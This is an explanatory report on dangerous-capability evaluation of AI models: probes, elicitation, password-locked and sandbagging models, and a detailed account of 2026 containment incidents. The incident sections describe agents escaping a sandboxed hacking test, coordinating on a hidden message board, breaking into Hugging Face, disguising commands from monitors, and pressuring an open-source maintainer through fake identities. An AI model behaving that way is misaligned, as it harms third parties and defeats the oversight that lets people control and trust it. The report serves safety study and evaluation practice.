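# Assessing dangerous AI capabilities without eliciting them

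## What does it mean to assess a capability without eliciting it?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would materially help someone, or the system itself, to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that its members are usually concerned about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a system carries out on its own. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would make a model too risky without strong safeguards, so a test result can delay a release.

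The direct way to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability is to get the model to use it. Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When the task is dangerous, a successful test may produce a working attack on software, advice on growing a pathogen, or an image that is illegal to make. Other methods try to determine whether the model has the capability without producing such output, and some never run the model.

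### Knowing something and saying it

Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Suppose a bank puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss only accounts. When a customer asks for a lasagne recipe, the chatbot declines, though the same model would write one under a different instruction. The bank's chatbot has the capability to write recipes but almost no propensity to write them.

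If a tester asks a chatbot a hundred cooking questions and it refuses them all, the tester has measured its propensity to answer, but could easily mistake the refusals for a lack of ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns assessors about this error and about a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reflects this caution by defining capabilities as what a system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, goes further and argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one testing configuration.

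A chatbot that declines to give a recipe may still hold the information for it in its weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, often billions of them, and they make up most of the trained model. A forward pass is one run of an input through the weights. In a language model, each pass scores every possible next word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-word recipe takes several hundred forward passes. Each pass also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

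A probe is a simple classifier or readout that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might run the model on 500 questions it can answer and 500 it cannot, recording the activations *h* at one layer each time. The researcher then fits a set of multipliers *w* so that the weighted sum *w·h* is high for the first group and low for the second. Before the model writes anything, the sum predicts whether it can answer a new question. Such a probe might show that the bank's chatbot knows the recipe. Strictly, though, it detects a pattern that went along with knowing the answer in the researcher's examples, which is weaker evidence than a written recipe.

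People also share LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small files of weight changes that specialise an existing model and so change what it can do. Suppose a model has a square table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter leaves *W* unchanged and stores two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the specialised model uses *W + BA*. If each thin table is 16 numbers wide, the two together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Adapters are easy to make and swap. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that the hosting site CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month.

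### A ladder of methods

The methods form a ladder, ordered by how close each comes to the dangerous act.

1. The assessor reads documents about the model: how much computation went into training it, what data the developer used or removed, how the developer designed the system.
2. The assessor forecasts from other models. Smaller or older models have known scores, and the trend through them gives an estimate for the new one, sometimes before it exists.
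3. The assessor inspects the weights, doing arithmetic on the numbers in the file with no forward pass.
4. The assessor runs the model but reads only its activations, and discards the output or never produces it.
5. The assessor sets a harmless stand-in task, chosen because success or failure on it should track success or failure on the dangerous one.
6. The assessor sets the dangerous task itself, in a contained setting.

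A method can avoid eliciting a capability and still run the model. Only the first three rungs avoid running it, while rung 4 does run it. For example, Suriyakumar and colleagues, who call the general problem "Evaluation without Generation", feed an image model random noise and record its activations as it works through its steps. One experiment used 1,024 separate noise samples for each adapter. The model runs thousands of times without producing a picture. Non-generative assessment means judging what a model can do without producing the output in question, and it includes both this method and the inspection of weights.

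Rung 5 involves elicitation, often a lot of it, but on harmless tasks. The assessor may coach the model, give it tools and let it try many times. Here, "without eliciting" means without eliciting the dangerous behaviour.

Real assessments do not always fit neatly on one rung. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe, usually by running both on general science or coding tests, so it combines rungs 2 and 5. In a bottleneck assessment, which is on rung 5, the developer asks experts which skill a would-be attacker most needs to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice attempting a biological weapon, and tests whether the model supplies it. A threat simulation assessment simulates a large part of an attack and is on or near rung 6. For biology, novices might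 work through a simulated sequence of key steps, some of them with the model and others without it. Developers can start with the least demanding comparison and move to higher rungs only if the result is inconclusive, though in practice they often run several types at once.

Containment on rung 6 can be more or less strict. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the measures this British government body now applies to its own tests, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The institute made these changes in the same season that OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

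### What access each rung needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as activations or the probability of each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on chosen data. White-box access is full access, so the evaluator can read and alter the activations, see the gradients (how much a small change in each weight would change the result) and fine-tune the model towards any objective.

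They treat information about the model separately. It ranges from a bare list of topics the developer excluded from training to permission to run controlled searches of the training data. Rung 1 depends entirely on this second kind of access.

| Rung | Runs the assessed model? | What the assessor needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents | No | Disclosure by the developer | The developer; outsiders see what it publishes or shares |
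| 2. Forecasts | No | Scores and training details of other models | The developer; outsiders for published models |
| 3. Weights | No | White-box access that includes the weights themselves | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| 4. Activations | Yes | Grey-box access or deeper | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| 5. Stand-in tasks | Yes | Black-box access; grey-box to fine-tune | The developer, outside evaluators, ordinary users |
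| 6. Dangerous task | Yes | Black-box access, ideally to a version without refusals | The developer, selected evaluators, government institutes |

Less hazardous ways of assessing a model generally require more access to it. Giving a model a dangerous task requires little more than a way to send it text. Reading its weights or activations produces nothing harmful, but it requires the access that developers guard most closely, because that access could help a thief copy the model. An outside evaluator who wants to assess a model's cyberattack capabilities but can only send it prompts therefore has little choice but to use some elicitation.

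However, anyone with the hardware can apply every rung to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper, Mindermann and Galeev drafted with more than 100 contributors, puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Independent researchers can therefore develop methods for rungs 3 and 4 on fairly recent models, but they must assume that the results carry over to the newest ones.

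Researchers have disagreed for some time about how much access an audit needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for the claim in its title. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, but under the second, an assessment at the bottom of the ladder, which uses only documents and trends, does not meet the minimum.

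Outside evaluators have mostly had only that minimum access, and for short periods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have meant testing a version of the model through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend placing evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's.

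This has begun on a small scale. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would take part. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, which largely concern propensity, so they do little yet to help an outsider judge a dangerous capability from the inside. Governments cannot count on early access either. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported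 that the American government wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before its British counterpart tested them.

### Present, absent, or how large

An assessor may want to know whether a capability is present, whether it is absent, or how strong it is, and no method is equally good at establishing all three.

Elicitation can show that a model has a capability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. One working attack on a realistic target is enough to show that the capability is present, provided the model did not simply copy the attack from its training data. A hundred failures may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the next prompt would have worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Refusals are especially poor evidence of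 absence, because safety guardrails can be bypassed. The same document cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems.

An inability claim is a claim that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. Such claims are hard to support by testing, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Assessors can raise that bound by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, but they cannot tell from the score alone how far the bound still is from the worst the model could do.

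The lower rungs have different strengths. Documents can help show that a model lacks a capability, since a small model trained only on legal contracts is unlikely to give laboratory advice, but they seldom prove that a model has one. Forecasts estimate how large a capability is, with a margin of error that depends on how regular the trend is. Weights and activations can reveal a capability if the assessor already has examples of what it looks like inside a model. If the assessor finds no match, the capability may still be present but look different from those examples.

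The value of a stand-in task depends on how it relates to the real one. If the stand-in is a step that no attacker can skip, and the model fails it while performing as well as it can, the assessor has good reason to conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Success on that step is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because an attacker would still have to complete all the other steps.

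### Reading a detector's score

Many methods on rungs 3 and 4 produce a detector that scores each model or adapter. Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a detector gives nine adapters suspicion scores. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless adapter. The harmful adapter scores higher in all but three of them (0.6 against 0.7, and 0.3 against 0.7 and 0.4). The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful adapter scores higher, which is 17/20, or 0.85.

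To act on the scores, someone has to choose a cut-off. At 0.5 the detector misses one of the four harmful adapters (a false negative) and flags one of the five harmless ones (a false positive), so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 catches all four harmful adapters but doubles the false positive rate to 40 per cent. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases, so it is no help in choosing between the cut-offs.

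It also doesn't account for how rare the harmful cases are. A developer that assesses four models a year can tolerate an occasional false alarm, which requires another round of tests. But if a hosting site receives 100,000 adapters a month, 100 of them harmful, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1 per cent will flag 90 harmful adapters and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

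## What does behavioural elicitation find?

In behavioural elicitation, an evaluator gives a model a task, scores its output, then changes the set-up and tries again. The first score is rarely the best. On some tests the first and best scores differ by a fraction of a point, while on others the same model goes from scoring zero to beating human experts.

### Ways to raise a score

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. Clearer instructions help because a model may fail a task by misreading it. Asking the model to show its working also helps, because each forward pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation and lets it build on partial results before it answers.

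Tools and agent software usually add more. A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software, often called a scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. A model with a command line can try an attack, read the error message and correct the mistake.

Evaluators also let a model try many times. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* test runs succeed, the estimate is

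pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose 3 of 12 runs succeed. Then pass@1 is 25 per cent, but pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent, for exactly the same model.

Whether pass@1 or pass@k matters more depends on how freely the attacker can retry. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hackers usually know at once whether an attack has worked, and that someone attacking a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. Pass@1 is the better guide when the target is a login page that locks after a few failures.

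A refusal scores zero, so developers also test helpful-only versions, and they can fine-tune a model on the task itself. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and the higher score alone doesn't show which. The distinction hardly matters if the developer plans to release the weights, because an attacker could do the same training. But if the public can only prompt the model, a fine-tuned score may overstate what they could get from it.

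### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Two teams can easily get different scores from the same model because there is so much to adjust. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute drew up to make its own teams' results comparable.

An experiment under the protocol needs a baseline score from an ordinary set-up, so that researchers can tell what a new prompt or tool added. They decide what kind of analysis they are doing and run a small pilot study. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They keep the test data out of the data they use for tuning. They report what failed as well as what worked, in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats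 the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change.

To illustrate the rule about leakage, suppose fifty prompts each give a model a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and an evaluator tries all of them on the same 20 questions. The best-scoring prompt will typically get about 15 right by luck. An evaluator who reports 75 per cent has overstated the model's ability and will only find out by testing the prompt on new questions.

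*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose members include AISI and its counterparts in other countries, recommends three separate sets of questions: perhaps two to five questions for exploring by hand, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at beforehand, for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set can tune on less of it. The network also wants evaluators to record each change they made and why, how much reasoning they allowed, whether safeguards were on, and which company ran the model, because the same model's performance can vary between providers.

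AISI also varies the elicitation to represent different attackers. Some have the skill to build agent software and the money to run several copies of a model at once, while others have only a chatbot subscription. A score achieved after weeks of expert tuning helps estimate what the first group could do, but may greatly overstate what the second could.

### From the first score to the best

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. AISI also runs its own hacking tests, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string of text. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing.

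AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt could use. One recent model had a time horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same change raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. This second comparison is less certain because AISI has elsewhere put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

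The budget matters this much because long tasks use more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that worry evaluators. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model AISI tested managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

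In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost just around $10, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so there was no obvious point at which to stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports no plateau for seven models on two simulated networks.

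Hacking may be unusually responsive to this treatment. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets and up to 999 submissions per attempt on five tests in fields other than hacking.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from first submission to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
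| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

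The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems. The gap also depends on the starting token budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows a gain of about a point or less on the same tests because their usual budgets are already large.

The last column somewhat overstates the models' performance. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right. On HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, they took the best score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. A hacker gets that kind of feedback from the target, but a novice following laboratory advice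 may wait days for it, so there is less reason in biology to expect gains like AISI's.

Even a small budget can raise scores substantially. Wei and colleagues started with an openly available coding model that solved 58 per cent of 36 high-school hacking tasks on a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing under $36, they raised the score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent. The most effective method was to have the model revise its own task instructions after each failure. Part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts, as in the pass@k example, but training helped even without extra attempts. After being fine-tuned on 33 of its own successful runs, the model did better on tasks it had not seen.

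The starkest gap comes from biology. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a well-funded attacker could do with the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI trained one version only to stop refusing. It trained another, starting from a near-final version of the original model, both to stop refusing and to do biology tasks with a web browser, in a single run. On one set of long-form questions, the release version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the human expert baseline.

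Wallace and colleagues attribute that rise to both new skill and the end of the refusals. On other tests, elicitation reached its limits. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness. Asking many copies of the model and taking the most common answer did not help. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

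A company's conclusion about its own product warrants some caution, but this kind of test is much more informative than testing the release version and reporting that it refuses. It also appears to be uncommon. A former OpenAI researcher argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that OpenAI was the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence that it had followed through.

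### Models built to hide an ability

In all these cases, nobody knows the model's maximum capability, so nobody can say how much of it the evaluators elicited. Some researchers have avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they can measure.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password was the known upper limit, and they tried to reach it without using the password. The tasks were coding, mathematics, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions.

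Fine-tuning recovered hidden performance with very little data. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, presumably because the ability was already in the weights and training only had to change when the model used it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Their answers are single letters, which teach the model little and are easy to memorise. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance on the others.

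The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained well short of its full capability, however many demonstrations it saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers, often worked. It largely failed in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model then produced almost no correct answers to reward.

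Fine-tuning opened these locks fairly easily, but it might not work as well on stronger ones. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested this on ordinary password-locked models and on models made with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's activations on chosen inputs so that it cannot complete an answer. A password also restored the circuit-broken models' ability, but they resisted elicitation better than the ordinary password-locked models.

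The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds chosen numbers to a model's activations during a forward pass to shift its output in a chosen way. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting brought out the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

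A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, whereas a working program has to stay correct for hundreds of tokens, so a prompt could plausibly recover a hidden ability on the first task but not the second. This is awkward for evaluators because multiple-choice tests are cheap to run and common, but eliciting a hidden ability on one is weak evidence that the same prompts would work on a realistic task.

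In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team try to work out which ones did. Prompting misled the second team, because some ordinary models improved more in response to new prompts than one of the models that were hiding ability, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores. Training the models to stop refusing did not help either, and it lowered many scores.

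Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both models, although the second team ran out of time to try it on the one test where it would have exposed the second model. It also raised the scores of some ordinary models by about 10 points, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was hiding ability. The size of the increase also does not measure what a model could do before training. After training on a single game of noughts and crosses, most of the models won nearly every game, because their opponent always played the same moves and they could repeat the winning sequence.

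Fine-tuning therefore has the best record, but that record comes from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues built both of their hiding models from the same base model and warn that password locks may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in a real system. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Good demonstrations for fine-tuning may also be hard to get. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write a demonstration of it.

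### What a low score leaves open

Evaluators can check whether a low score reflects the model or their own effort by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may only mean that their particular set-up had stopped helping. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, the oldest apparently because it was too weak to get further and the newest because it was already completing most of the steps.

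Even a thorough test's results depend on the elicitation methods available at the time. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out abilities in models long after release, and better agent software keeps appearing. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

Models can also recognise tests, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests an evaluation. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none does not show that the model failed to recognise the test. Measuring recognition that a model doesn't put into words is an open research problem. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would also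 make a score poor evidence of ability.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do, though this gets less attention. A model may find the answers online or in a file left on the test machine. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers now train models on tasks that closely resemble the tests, so a high score may not carry over to real work. It also distinguishes average performance from the best a system can do with enough resources, and recommends that people step in when something unrelated to the capability being tested, such as a broken server, stops a run. That is sensible for early warning, but the result is a best case. Measuring how much the model would help an actual person takes a human uplift trial.

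Published work often omits the conditions behind a score. *Frontier Lag* found that, among academic papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent of full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish each capability score as a lower bound, together with the elicitation they used, and that independent parties need the resources to try what the developers could not. The elicitation details would let readers distinguish a model that failed with 50 million tokens and task-specific training from one that failed on a single prompt.

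## What harm can elicitation itself cause?

Evaluators can raise a model's score by switching off its safeguards, giving it more tokens and running it many times, but these changes can also make the test more dangerous. OpenAI made all three changes in a hacking test in July 2026, and the models escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

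ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to estimate the most its models could do. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

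The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The models could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that many agents shared and that did have internet access.

OpenAI had two months of warning. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files it could not access and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they read on the board. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the board or its importance.

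On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. It went on until 4 July, when the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the service down, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

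By the following day, agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what they did next. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work.

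On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the site. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They got from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. METR's team estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

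Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had broken in. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend the company with a model from a leading American lab, but its guardrails hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models attacking Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards.

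OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. By then OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. That activity set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

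### Why the test got out of hand

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also given some agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers can use, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the board. A large budget is good practice for finding a model's limit, but here it also gave stuck agents longer to look for workarounds.

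The number of agents mattered too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board unprompted, about two would do so in a test with 20,000 agents, and hundreds of others could then find it. Some agents that found the real board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they did not stop the attack.

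METR's team concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the test's answers, as early reports had said. The agents had figured out within hours how to generate the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The missing check also meant that an agent could have passed a task without hacking the target at all. The test could therefore have overstated the models' hacking ability, and the evidence of what they could really do came from an attack that nobody had planned.

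The harm in OpenAI's capability test came from the models' propensities. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and agent software it uses for customers could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use. It also suggests that OpenAI could have made the test much safer while keeping it useful, since a model told to stay inside the test network could still hack its assigned target.

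Monitoring would have interfered even less. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model can hack has to turn off classifiers that block hacking, but can leave on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors knowing what had happened.

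METR's outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July and did not try to confirm OpenAI's report, so the account of the early warnings comes largely from the company. METR and OpenAI also disagree about how well agents falsified their records. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see.

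### Outside evaluators had incidents too

In the same month, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated company networks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

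In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or about one in five. This should not be taken as the model's general rate of misbehaviour. The actions were connected, as later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also not told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs without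 that mistake.

Alongside its account of the AISI incident, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a simpler failure at the security company Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave it to them. The made-up target in one task happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real website, apparently thinking it was part of the test, and a better-behaved model might well have done the same.

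Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had incidents involving models running without their normal cyber safeguards for a test. In one case, the model was running in a third party's misconfigured environment. The company paused some of its work and later resumed most of it.

### The September pause

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes stricter isolation for risky work and a new requirement to monitor every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes whether an alert of the most serious kind is a false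 alarm.

Another model escaped containment on 20 September. Its training run used a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, but the model reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

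OpenAI responded by pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company expected to need further pauses as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The first pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

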